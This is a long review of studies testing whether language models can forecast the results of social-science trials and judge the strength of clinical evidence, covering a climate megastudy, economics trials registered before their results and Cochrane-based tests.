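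Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate interventions or none. For example, some read about the scientific consensus, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task that let participants plant up to eight trees. All three outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 100.

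Three small models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated every participant. Each prompt gave a real person's age, gender, country, education, possessions and political views, along with the intervention that person had received. Li and Ji compared the results with those of two ordinary regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to human answers from the data.

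| Method | Average error in a person's answer (points) | Average error in the effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models, personal profile only | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Language models, with answers from six similar people | 22.8–25.0 | Worse in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Language models, reasoning from values to behaviour | Mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

The language models were only 7 per cent worse than the regressions at predicting individual answers, but their errors in estimating effects were more than twice as large. Giving a model the real answers of six similar people produced the most realistic responses, so a careful user with no experimental results would have chosen that prompt. But for Claude's forecasts of tree planting, that prompt raised the error in the estimated effect from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The prompt that asked models to work out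 a person's values and beliefs before answering gave the best estimates of effects, but a check for realism would not reliably have picked it.

Realism was also a poor guide to where the models could be trusted. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Two further climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, also showed no consistent relationship.

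The correlation is probably weak partly because the human data are noisy. With 62 countries and 12 groups, the average group in each country had only about 80 people. Individual answers varied so widely that even perfect forecasts might have missed the measured effects by three or four points. This makes it hard to tell which countries the models forecast well. But noise doesn't explain why the models' errors were larger overall, because the regressions were subject to the same noise and came close to that limit.

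### When attitudes and behaviour part company

The models did worst on tree planting, and Li and Ji offer a plausible reason. The correlation between belief in climate change and the number of trees planted was 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 among GPT's simulated ones, so the simulation seems to have overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs.

Li and Ji also rewrote some of the messages to reverse their arguments. GPT's predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should have, but its predictions for tree planting moved up or down with no clear pattern. Telling the model that behaviour changes more slowly than attitudes improved its predictions for one intervention, made almost no difference for a second and made them considerably worse for a third.

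The values-based prompt raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, even further from the human figure. The better effect estimates from this prompt therefore don't show that the model captured how people behave, and the improvement might not carry over to another topic.

This is a serious weakness for social policy. Scared Straight's prison visits improved teenagers' attitudes towards crime but did not reduce their offending. A model that infers behaviour from attitudes would make the same mistake as the programme's supporters and predict that it works.

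### Weighing the two studies

Li and Ji's results don't overturn the Nature study. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared predicted effects with real ones, rather than inferring accuracy from human-looking answers. They mainly tested whether GPT-4 could tell larger effects from smaller ones, while Li and Ji measured how far each prediction was from the truth. Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 overestimated effects, which is consistent with Li and Ji's results.

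The settings also differ. GPT-4 forecast the results of American survey experiments, a kind of research well represented in English-language text. Li and Ji used smaller models and data from 62 countries, and one of their outcomes was something participants did rather than said. They acknowledge that larger or newer models might do better and that other subjects might give different results. Their main experiment tested 11 interventions on shared outcomes, which essentially makes it a megastudy, and GPT-4's forecasts were also weaker for megastudies.

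Both studies support using simulations to narrow a long list of messages before testing the best ones on people. Li and Ji recommend this, along with correcting predictions against similar experiments where these exist. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) distinguishes predicting from measuring. A forecaster can predict an election well without talking to any voters, but the forecast isn't a measurement of public opinion. Similarly, a simulation that predicts well can be useful even if its imaginary people are unconvincing. Models can also make predictions without simulating people. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) had them forecast effects directly from descriptions of planned trials.

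Neither study shows that a model could forecast the effect of a year of tutoring on examination results, or of a job programme on earnings. Those effects depend on staff, attendance and what people would have done otherwise, and a short text conveys little of this. I expect the megastudies and the tree-planting task to be a better guide to how well models forecast such programmes than GPT-4's success with survey answers.

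### Judging what happened in real classrooms

Teachers' everyday decisions are harder to turn into an experiment. *Edustories* (Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,492 case studies from 241 trainee teachers in Czech schools. Each describes a pupil's background and difficult behaviour, what the teacher did, and the outcome. The most common problem was verbal disruption, and the most common response was to talk to the pupil.

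Six open models read everything about each case except the outcome and predicted whether the intervention had led to long-term success, partial or short-term success, or failure. Five education experts assessed 310 of the same cases. The best model, Qwen3-30B, was right 58 per cent of the time and the weakest 46 per cent, while the experts ranged from 57 to 64 per cent. The models had particular trouble telling lasting success from temporary success. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion. The researchers left out the largest models and all commercial ones, so the results don't show how the leading systems of 2026 would do.

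The experts had the slightly different task of rating how appropriate each intervention was on a scale from -2 to +2, and the researchers converted these ratings into predictions. Only a rating of -2 counted as a prediction of failure, which may explain why the best expert identified no failures. The experts' scores may therefore understate how well they could have done by predicting outcomes directly.

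It is also unclear whether any model or expert beat the simple rule of always predicting long-term success. Štefánik and colleagues state that 45 per cent of the test cases were long-term successes, so the rule would score 45 per cent. But their breakdown of Qwen's answers matches its score of 58 per cent only if the share was about 62 per cent. If the higher share is correct, the rule would have beaten every model and come close to the best expert.

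The outcomes are the trainee teachers' own judgements, and there was no comparison group. A pupil who stops interrupting after a talk with the teacher might have stopped anyway. A model could therefore learn to predict these reports very well without being able to identify which interventions change how pupils behave.

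## Economics trials forecast before their results were known

Unlike the Czech case studies, trials have comparison groups, and many economists publish a detailed plan of a trial before they know its result. A tester can give the plan to a model, ask how large the effect will be, and mark the answer when the paper comes out. Eva Vivalt, who also co-wrote the study of human forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, did this in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*

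In an earlier study, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) described 276 economics field experiments to GPT models and had them choose between the real conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. The models were right 78 per cent of the time, but journals had already published the results. The team also removed the numbers from the conclusions because predicting the size of an effect still seemed too hard. Vivalt asked for effect sizes and used only papers that first appeared in 2026.

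### From 14,103 questions to 1,459

Vivalt took study plans from the public registries of the American Economic Association and the Open Science Framework. She found 100 candidate studies, of which 39 had a detailed enough plan and no sign of results before 2026. All but two were randomized. Their subjects included AI tutoring, help for job seekers, HIV medication, food waste in Peruvian restaurants and hotels, and the treatment of applicants to nursing homes.

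Claude Opus 5 then wrote forecasting questions from the plans, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model received the finished papers. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change a shop visitor's chance of buying something. Only about a tenth of the questions remained after the later steps.

| Questions left | What the step required |
|---|---|
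| 14,103 | A question about an identifiable intervention, outcome, population and scale |
| 5,307 | A matching number in the finished paper |
| 3,171 | Enough information to convert the result to SD |
| 3,068 | A treatment effect, not some other figure such as a check that the groups started out alike |
| 1,519 | A result that closely answers the question |
| 1,459 | No questions about how an effect changes with a continuous characteristic |

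The first cut is the largest because plans allow far more comparisons than papers report. A plan with five outcomes, four subgroups and three follow-up dates yields 60 possible questions, and the paper might report ten of the results. The later cut from 3,068 to 1,519 removed questions whose nearest result concerned, for example, a different group or period. Each pair of question and result received a match score from 0 to 100 and two further assessments. Vivalt kept a pair only if it scored at least 60 and neither assessment found a material mismatch. These checks were made without access to the forecasts, so a good forecast could not help a doubtful pair pass. Restoring the last 60 questions removed made almost no difference to the results.

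The surviving questions, which came from 36 papers, are a selected group because the researchers decided which results to report. Vivalt acknowledges that her findings apply only to reported results that she could match and convert.

### A test window for each model

The models received the plan, the questions and instructions about units, but had no web search or other tools. For each question they returned a mean forecast and several quantiles, including the 10th and 90th percentiles. For example, a model might forecast a mean of 0.08 SD, with a 10 per cent chance of a result below -0.03 and a 10 per cent chance of one above 0.20. The range between those two percentiles is an 80 per cent predictive interval, meaning it should contain the result 80 per cent of the time.

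Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its developer says its knowledge ends. Newer models therefore had fewer papers to forecast.

| Model | Reported cutoff | Papers released from | Papers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | January 2026 | 36 | 1,459 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 36 | 1,459 |
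| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | January 2026 | 36 | 1,459 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | January 2026 | February 2026 | 32 | 1,386 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | May 2026 | 21 | 862 |

### How far off the forecasts were

Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error was 0.098, which would be 0.8 and 1.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Its mean squared error was 0.021.

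Vivalt compared this with two simple rules. One always predicts zero, and the other predicts the average effect in all the other papers from the same period, which a real forecaster could not have known in advance. The percentages below are calculated from her figures for papers released from May onwards.

| How the squared errors are averaged | Astra | Always zero | Other papers' average | Astra's gain over zero | Gain over other papers' average |
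|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper counts equally (21 papers) | 0.0213 | 0.0400 | 0.0348 | 47% | 39% |
| Each question counts equally (862 questions) | 0.0162 | 0.0255 | 0.0254 | 36% | 36% |
| Papers equal, where the standard error is known (19 papers) | 0.0236 | 0.0474 | 0.0414 | 50% | 43% |
| The same 19 papers, with sampling error removed | 0.0145 | 0.0383 | 0.0323 | 62% | 55% |

The last row removes sampling error from the scores. Even a forecaster who knew the true effect of every intervention would miss the published results, because chance moves each trial's estimate. On average, the squared error from chance alone equals the square of the trial's standard error. In these 19 papers that comes to 0.0091, which Vivalt subtracts from every method's score. The gaps between the methods stay the same, but each becomes a larger share of the remaining error. This is a fairer way to judge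 forecasts of the true effect. The last row should be compared with the row above, which uses the same questions, so removing sampling error raises the gain over zero from 50 to 62 per cent.

Squaring the errors also makes the improvement look larger than it would seem to a user. Astra's mean error is 0.098 SD, 20 per cent smaller than the 0.122 SD from predicting the other papers' average. Its median error is 35 per cent smaller.

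Astra's error is still large compared with the effects of most social programmes. Its root-mean-square error is 0.12 SD (the square root of 0.0145), twice the average effect in the 141 large education trials. A few badly forecast papers raise this figure, with one accounting for roughly a fifth of the total squared error. But even the median error, 0.053 SD, is about as large as the typical effect of a promising school programme. Forecasts this accurate could distinguish an outstanding programme from ordinary ones, but often couldn't show whether an ordinary programme works at all.

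The four January papers suggest that models can spot unusually large effects. Always predicting zero gives a squared error of 0.086 on the 36 papers from January onwards but 0.054 on the 32 from February onwards, so the January papers must have had very large effects on average. One of them, which tested supervised Khan Academy sessions in Indian schools, describes the learning gains as "massive". GPT-5.5's error hardly changes without those four papers. On the four alone, its squared error is about 0.03, compared with 0.34 for predicting zero.

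The recent models were hard to tell apart. On the May papers, five of the six had squared errors between 0.021 and 0.024, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.030. When Vivalt sent Fable 5 the same requests again, its error on the February papers moved by 0.003, which is more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5 on the May papers. Changing the prompt also made little difference, unlike on the 40 famous policy findings. She tried one prompt that asked the models to consider the relevant literature first and another that asked them to think through several scenarios, but neither was consistently better.

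### What the 862 questions were about

Two papers supplied 594 of the 862 questions from May onwards. One reports a trial that gave Brazilians newspaper subscriptions during an election (319 questions), and the other tests whether nursing homes respond differently to applicants of different races (275 questions). If every question counts equally, these two papers get more than two-thirds of the weight. Weighting papers equally avoids this, but then four papers with only one question each count as much as the Brazilian one.

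The plans for both large papers also included pilot findings. The nursing-home plan reported racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes from an earlier, smaller run. This makes some of its questions much easier, although using a pilot is a sensible way to forecast. When Vivalt excluded all papers with pilot findings to check whether they explained the result, Astra's gains over the two rules stayed almost the same, at about 48 and 39 per cent.

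Few of the papers study the kind of choice that a headteacher or a city official faces. Only two of the 21 tested a programme for school pupils. Both involved AI tutoring, and together they supplied 17 questions. None of the papers was about crime or homelessness. Several were survey experiments, a kind of study whose results GPT-4 had already forecast well. Audits such as the nursing-home study measure discrimination but don't test a remedy for it. The larger January sample has more relevant papers, including ones on phone bans in schools, remote learning in Chicago and support for job seekers.

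### Were the forecasts the right size?

GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments had been about twice as large as the real effects, but Vivalt found much less exaggeration. For each model, she fitted a straight line predicting the results from the forecasts. The slope is 1 if a forecast 0.10 SD higher goes with a result 0.10 SD higher on average, and 0.5 if the model doubles every effect. On the May papers, the slopes were 0.86 for Opus 4.8 and Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5, so the differences between each model's forecasts were only slightly too large.

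Forecasts can have big errors in both directions and still give a slope near 1, because the errors can cancel out. Each question also counts equally in these slopes, so the two papers with the most questions dominate them. Forecasts for a new school programme may therefore still need shrinking.

The predictive intervals did well too. For five of the six models, between 74.7 and 82.9 per cent of results fell inside the 80 per cent intervals. For GPT-5.1 the figure was 65.3 per cent, the only statistically significant shortfall. A test on 21 to 36 papers could easily miss moderate overconfidence in the other five, but their intervals were better calibrated than those models have given on other numerical questions. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90 per cent intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the year's silver deficit. The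 best model's intervals contained 79.1 per cent of the answers, and GPT-5.1's contained 74.6 per cent. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), 99 per cent intervals for estimation puzzles contained 65 per cent of the answers on average.

Part of the reason may be that treatment effects are easier to forecast. Most are close to zero in SD terms, whereas the answers to the news questions ranged from fractions to hundreds of thousands. Most models' coverage fell below 65 per cent for the largest quantities. The newer models may also be better at this, since GPT-5.1 fell about 15 points short on both the trials and the news questions.

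A model could also reach 80 per cent coverage by giving the same wide range every time, so Vivalt sorted the questions into five groups by interval width. Errors were generally larger where intervals were wider, and Qin and Andriushchenko found the same pattern in the news questions. A model's stated uncertainty is therefore some guide to which forecasts to trust. But the models were prompted to allow for sampling error, so an interval can be wide just because the planned trial is small, even if there is little uncertainty about the intervention.

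The intervals could also change which ideas get a trial. A funder that can afford to test only a few ideas may prefer an intervention with a modest expected effect but a real chance of a large one. When Vivalt ranked the questions by their 90th percentile instead of their mean, between 21 and 40 per cent of the top tenth changed, depending on the model. Some of those changes will reflect noisier trials rather than more promising interventions.

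### Earlier trials as a rival forecaster

Someone who wants to predict the result of a new trial of cash transfers would normally start from earlier trials. Vivalt tested how well this works on her 2020 collection of development studies, which included 47 combinations of an intervention and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, with at least three papers each. She removed one paper at a time, averaged the rest with a random-effects meta-analysis (the kind of weighted average that the Toolkit uses), and compared that average with the removed paper's result.

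The meta-analysis had a median error of 0.093 SD, a mean error of 0.170 SD and a squared error of 0.095. Astra's squared error of 0.021 is 78 per cent lower, but the comparison favours Astra because the older studies had larger effects, which leave more room for large errors. Vivalt therefore shrank the historical effects until their average squared size matched that of the May papers. This reduced the meta-analysis's squared error to 0.035 and Astra's advantage to 40 per cent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Four of the five models tested did significantly better than the rescaled meta-analysis on the February papers, but none did on the January or May papers.

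Averaging earlier trials of the same intervention was a weak benchmark. After rescaling, the two sets of effects have the same average squared size, so always predicting zero should score about 0.040 on the historical data too. The averages improved on that by only about 12 per cent. Some of them used just two studies, but restricting the test to combinations with at least five papers barely helped. The larger problem is probably that effects vary from place to place, as they do within the Toolkit's strands.

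A skilled analyst could take account of that variation, for instance with a model that adjusts for the participants' age or the programme's length. Vivalt estimates that such a model would have to explain at least 40 per cent of the variation in true effects to match Astra on the May papers. In her 2020 data, the best single characteristic explained about 10 per cent in the median case and 20 per cent on average.

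The comparison still can't show which method is better, because nobody applied both to the same trials. One set covers development programmes, often tested years ago, while the other covers topics ranging from patent drafting to property tax appeals. A fair test would have a model and a meta-analyst forecast the same new trials of well-studied interventions. Even then, the two methods wouldn't be fully independent, because a model's expectations come partly from earlier trials and reviews of them in its training data.

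### Could the models have seen the results?

Vivalt guarded against leaked results in three stages. She first looked for papers released after the relevant cutoffs. She then searched for earlier traces of the same findings in companion papers, seminar abstracts, slides, academics' CVs and the press, and dropped the whole paper if any result had come out early. She excluded one study because its author had described a similar finding in the media, even though the author hadn't mentioned the experiment. Finally, she required the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers but did recognize some results from papers she had already excluded.

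Reported cutoffs are a weaker safeguard than they sound. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues call them "more of a guideline than a guarantee" and give an example in which GPT-4o seemed to know of an event after its official cutoff. They argue that the only firm limit is a model's release date. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026), four months after its stated cutoff, and some of the papers in its test came out between those dates. Asking models what they recall is also unreliable. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) starts from the premise that language models cannot reliably judge whether something they know dates from after a given day.

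The older models' results are stronger evidence against leaks. Opus 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before any of the May papers appeared, yet its squared error on them was 0.0226, close to Astra's 0.0213. Even GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, beat the zero forecast by 25 per cent and the other papers' average by 14 per cent. It also forecast the four January papers with very large effects almost as well as GPT-5.5 did. Leaks might explain some of the small differences between recent models, but they probably don't explain most of the accuracy.

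Vivalt also removed each model's most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to half of the sample, as if their results had leaked. Every model still had a lower error than a forecast based on the average of the other papers. This check is demanding because it also discards accurate forecasts that didn't depend on leaks.

Information about results could still have reached the models through the plans. Researchers sometimes update a plan late in a study, and the plan for a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, dates from May 2026. It contained figures on how much pupils had used the software, which Vivalt deleted before any model saw the text. She can't rule out that some researchers revised a plan after glimpsing their results. When she left out every paper with deleted statistics, pilot findings or made-up example results, 16 papers remained, and Astra's error was still about half that of predicting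 zero.

### A plan is more than a question

The trial plans in this test described the participants, the intervention and how each outcome would be measured. Some also included a power calculation, which shows how small an effect the researchers wanted to be able to detect and so hints at what they expected. A headteacher who asks a chatbot whether AI tutoring works does not give it a trial plan.

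Vivalt found that models tended to forecast trials with longer descriptions more accurately, although the pattern varied between models and types of registration. She concedes that well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast, but finds this encouraging because researchers could improve forecasts by writing fuller plans. Writing more doesn't help someone who has only a vague idea to describe. It is also unclear whether the extra detail itself improves the forecasts, since researchers who plan carefully may run more predictable trials.

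*Predicting Causal Effects from Natural Language Queries using Structured Representations* (Martinelli, Piriyatamwong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more than 72,000 questions about the effects of interventions, some precise and others abstract or ambiguous. Its system turns each question into a structured description of an experiment, then uses a model trained on known effects to predict the size of the effect. This training cut the average error by 27 to 71 per cent compared with general models that were only given a prompt. The test doesn't show how much of its accuracy Astra would keep without the plans, but an experimenter could easily find out by replacing each plan with a one-sentence summary and asking for the forecasts again.

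Researchers had also chosen every intervention in Vivalt's sample, but a user who asks what to do about truancy first needs a list of possible interventions.

### No people made the same forecasts

No human forecasters answered Vivalt's questions, so her study doesn't measure whether AI predicts treatment effects better than people do. She argues that decision-makers often have no trial to rely on, so AI only needs to do better than their own guesses. That argument is sound, but her evidence that AI could do so comes from geopolitical forecasting, where the Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that models had probably matched the best human forecasters. The behavioural scientists who forecast nudges had much larger squared errors than a prediction of zero, whereas Astra's error on the 2026 trials was roughly half that of predicting zero. This favours the models, but the two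 tasks are different, and averaging the forecasts of people with good records might close some of the gap.

A contest due to open in December 2026 should provide a more direct comparison. Entrants in the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* will receive the plans of social science trials that are still running and forecast their results. Anyone may enter, alone or in a team, with any method, so the quality of the comparison with people will depend on who enters. Forecasts are due in March 2027. The organizers, who include researchers at Vivalt's university and the Social Science Prediction Platform, will remove any study that shares results before then, which eliminates most ways for results to leak. They will score accuracy and calibration as results arrive during 2027, and expect to announce the winners of $500,000 in prizes in January 2028.

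### What a good forecast can replace

A council can use a forecast instead of a guess when deciding whether to adopt a reading programme. Suppose the programme is worth its cost if it raises scores by at least 0.05 SD, and a model forecasts a gain of 0.10 SD, with an 80 per cent interval from -0.02 to 0.22. If the forecast is well calibrated and roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 70 per cent chance that a trial would find an effect above 0.05. That might justify trying the programme in a few schools, but the 30 per cent chance of a smaller effect is a good reason to run a trial before paying for an expensive national programme.

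Forecasts can also help decide which trials to run. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where the models are least certain and where an answer could change a decision. She also asks what people gain from a study whose result a model could mostly have predicted. Such studies are still useful because an error of 0.12 SD leaves open the most common policy question, which is whether a programme has a small benefit or none. Trials are also needed to keep checking the forecasts as programmes and models change.

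A substitute for trials can need a lot of checking, as work on job training shows. In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used machine learning on the tax records of all American adults to predict what trainees would have earned without their training. They checked their estimates against 37 randomized trials and found errors about as small as the trials' own. They applied the method to places and years without a trial only after this check. The same programme's effect on earnings varied substantially between locations and over time, which a forecast based on a general description of the programme would miss. The method needs data on what people earned after the training, so it can't help a government choose a programme that nobody has yet run.

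Language models can also help estimate an intervention's effect within a trial. Participants' outcomes differ partly for reasons unrelated to the intervention, which makes its effect harder to detect. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) has a language model predict each participant's outcome from information such as written text, then uses the predictions to account for some of those differences. This makes the estimated effect more precise when the predictions are good. Poor predictions do not bias the estimate, because the intervention is still assigned at random, and in moderate to large trials they should not make it less precise.

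## Clinical and public-health claims: can models state how strong the evidence is?

The models in Vivalt's study gave a range with every forecast, and most of the ranges were about the right width. Officials more often need to know how far they can trust existing studies. Medicine offers the best test of whether models can assess this, because reviewers have graded the evidence behind thousands of treatments separately from the size of the effect.

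### How reviewers grade medical evidence

Many reviewers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. They grade each outcome separately. Evidence from randomized trials normally starts at high, and evidence from observational studies at low. *Can Resistance Training Prevent Breast Cancer-Related Lymphedema?*, a review that applies GRADE, lists the five things reviewers look for when deciding whether to lower a grade:

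- Risk of bias: the studies have flaws, such as many participants dropping out.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree by more than chance would explain.
- Indirectness: the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question.
- Imprecision: the studies are too small to narrow down the effect.
- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results probably never appeared.

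*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from Cochrane, an international organization that reviews the evidence on health care. Two doses of a cholera vaccine cut cases by 37 per cent after one year, with high certainty, and by 64 per cent after two years, with moderate certainty. The larger effect is graded one level lower, probably because it combines two trials with inconsistent results, a 76 per cent reduction in one and 45 per cent in the other.

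Two American panels also rate the strength of evidence. The Community Preventive Services Task Force assesses public-health programmes, such as those against excessive drinking, and calls the evidence strong, sufficient or insufficient. The US Preventive Services Task Force grades services such as screening from A (strongly recommended) to D (recommended against), or I for insufficient evidence. Each grade from A to D combines the panel's certainty with the size of the benefit, so a D can rest on good evidence that a service doesn't help.

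### Reading a grade from inside a model

A model might contain information about evidence strength that doesn't appear in its answers. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tests this using 45,134 short clinical claims, of which 20,611 had a grade. It covers 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including some with extra training in medicine or step-by-step reasoning.

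As a model reads a claim, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh recorded the list at the end of each claim and trained a linear estimator to predict the grade from it. The estimator computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each of the four grades, then converts the sums into probabilities. Training on 14,425 claims adjusted only the weights in these sums, not the language model. Tayebi Arasteh then tested the estimator on 3,093 other claims.

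The models' median AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 71.8, averaged over the four grades. For the grade "low", the AUROC is the chance that the estimator gives a randomly chosen "low" claim a higher probability of being low than a randomly chosen claim with a different grade. Guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100.

Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to grade each claim directly. The median model chose the correct grade 22 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, and eight worked examples didn't help. Six of the 22 models gave no usable grades without examples. The correlation between stated and true grades was about zero (-0.03), compared with 0.34 for the estimator. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that their stated grades don't reflect.

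### What the estimator picked up

That signal came largely from wording. A simple program that counted words and word fragments predicted the grades better than the activations did, with an AUROC of 78.9, and adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse. The estimator also failed to transfer. When it was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, its AUROC fell to 52. On unfamiliar topics, the median AUROC was 58, ranging from 39 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The smallest model gave the best result, which would be odd if the estimator were detecting medical understanding.

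The origin of the grades explains much of this.

| Source | Graded claims | How the study assigned grades |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | Ranked single trials by risk of bias: best band moderate, middle low, worst very low |
| Medical practices that later trials overturned | 395 | Used the grade each practice seemed to deserve beforehand, almost always high |
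| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Strong became high, sufficient became moderate, insufficient became low |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | A became high, B moderate, C low, and D or I very low |

Trialstreamer supplied 96 per cent of the grades, and these describe how well a trial compares with others in the database, not how well all the research supports the claim. Suppose a badly run trial finds that statins lower cholesterol. The claim would be graded "very low", and a model that answered "high" because of the many other statin trials would be marked wrong. The claims also summarize findings and usually leave out the methods, so even a good doctor would have struggled to guess the grades.

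The other labels have problems too. More than three-quarters of the 513 "high" claims are about practices that later trials overturned or a task force advised against. A model that gave a low grade because of the reversal would be scored as wrong. Treating D as "very low" confuses good evidence of no benefit with a lack of evidence, much like the Toolkit pages that show blanks as zeros.

Each source also has its own writing style and mix of grades, so an estimator can do well by recognizing the source. Within a single source, the median AUROC was only 59.9. Tayebi Arasteh tested for this and reports it, along with the failure to transfer.

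The 25-point gap in accuracy between the estimator and the stated grades is also misleading. The estimator's median accuracy was 47.0 per cent, but answering "low" every time would have scored 48.5 per cent. The estimator learned from its training data that "low" was the most common grade, while the models had no access to this information. Tayebi Arasteh also suggests using the estimator to flag weakly supported claims for review. Its median accuracy at this was 70.6 per cent, but 72.9 per cent of the claims were weak, so flagging every claim would have been more accurate.

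The study gives good reason not to trust the grades that small open models attach to isolated claims, and little reason to think that these models have a hidden understanding of evidence strength. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or some training on grades might narrow the gap, and that commercial models remain untested.

### Asking GPT-5

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) partly fills that gap. Wang and Chen turned 8,533 Cochrane reviews into closed-book questions for GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The models had to answer yes, no or no evidence, and rate the quality of the evidence as high, moderate, low, very low or missing. GPT-5 got 67.8 per cent of the answers right but only 38.8 per cent of the ratings. GPT-4o mini got 60.3 per cent of the answers and 32.1 per cent of the ratings right.

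The correct answer was yes for 61 per cent of the reviews, so answering yes every time would have scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini. Even GPT-5 identified only 37 per cent of the cases where "no evidence" was correct, and only 30 per cent of its "no evidence" answers were right.

GPT-5 may be better at judging evidence quality than the 38.8 per cent suggests. Its answers were marked against a single overall rating that GPT-4o extracted from each review's abstract, but reviewers often grade outcomes differently, as in the cholera example. When an abstract gave no grade, the right answer was presumably "missing", which nobody could work out from the question.

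In another test, Wang and Chen had a model score the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations from 1 to 5. Recommendations based on several randomized trials averaged 4.1 to 4.2, and those based on limited data or expert opinion averaged 3.6 to 3.8. The order was right, but the scores were so close that a reader who saw 3.7 out of 5 would be unlikely to guess that the recommendation rested on expert opinion.

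GPT-5 was also more accurate on better-known research, scoring 59 per cent on the least-cited reviews and 79 per cent on the most-cited. The exams on policy and economics showed no such pattern, possibly because their questions came from more prominent studies.

### Can models reach the reviewers' conclusions?

Polzak and colleagues gave models the studies that Cochrane reviewers had used, so the models didn't need to recall them. The studies were full texts where these were free and abstracts otherwise. The test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome compares between two treatments. A model can answer that the outcome is higher, lower or the same with the first treatment, or it can answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

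DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, with 62.4 per cent, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4 per cent. Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence. It also rose when more of the individual studies agreed with the review's conclusion: DeepSeek V3 scored 92 per cent when all of them agreed and 41 per cent when none did. (DeepSeek V3 itself had judged which studies agreed, so this comparison is partly circular.)

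Polzak and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of scientific scepticism. Part of the pattern comes from the answer options, because "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" are usually correct when the certainty of the evidence is low, and the models seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often answered "no difference" instead.

One question concerned a trial in schools in which people exposed to a Covid case either tested daily or isolated for ten days. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects included both benefit and harm. All 24 models got this wrong, although they had the full text. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" without mentioning the missing data, and used a result for symptomatic infections when the question was about all infections. A headteacher who relied on that answer would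 think the trial had shown that the two policies led to similar infection rates.

A longer prompt asked models to describe each study's design and grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20 points.

The exam may be somewhat unfair to the models. They had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies, and abstracts often leave out the flaws that lead reviewers to lower a grade. Nobody tested human experts on the same material, and experts often disagree about study quality. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model's agreement with human reviewers on overall risk of bias was within the range found between human reviewers, which tops out at roughly 80 per cent. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models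 matched Cochrane's overall judgement in 57.5 or 70 per cent of cases, depending on which version of the rating they used.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun all of MedEvidence on newer models, but *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) adapted 203 MedEvidence questions for nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The real treatment in each question and its studies was replaced with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Models were more likely to express doubt about these treatments without the studies, but when given the studies, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatment. One model speculated that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable medical material.

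A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. On average, each model answered "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the substitutes than for the real treatments. Some of this trust is reasonable, because including studies with a question implies that they are reliable. But a chatbot that searches the web will also find bad studies, and its users may assume that it has checked them.

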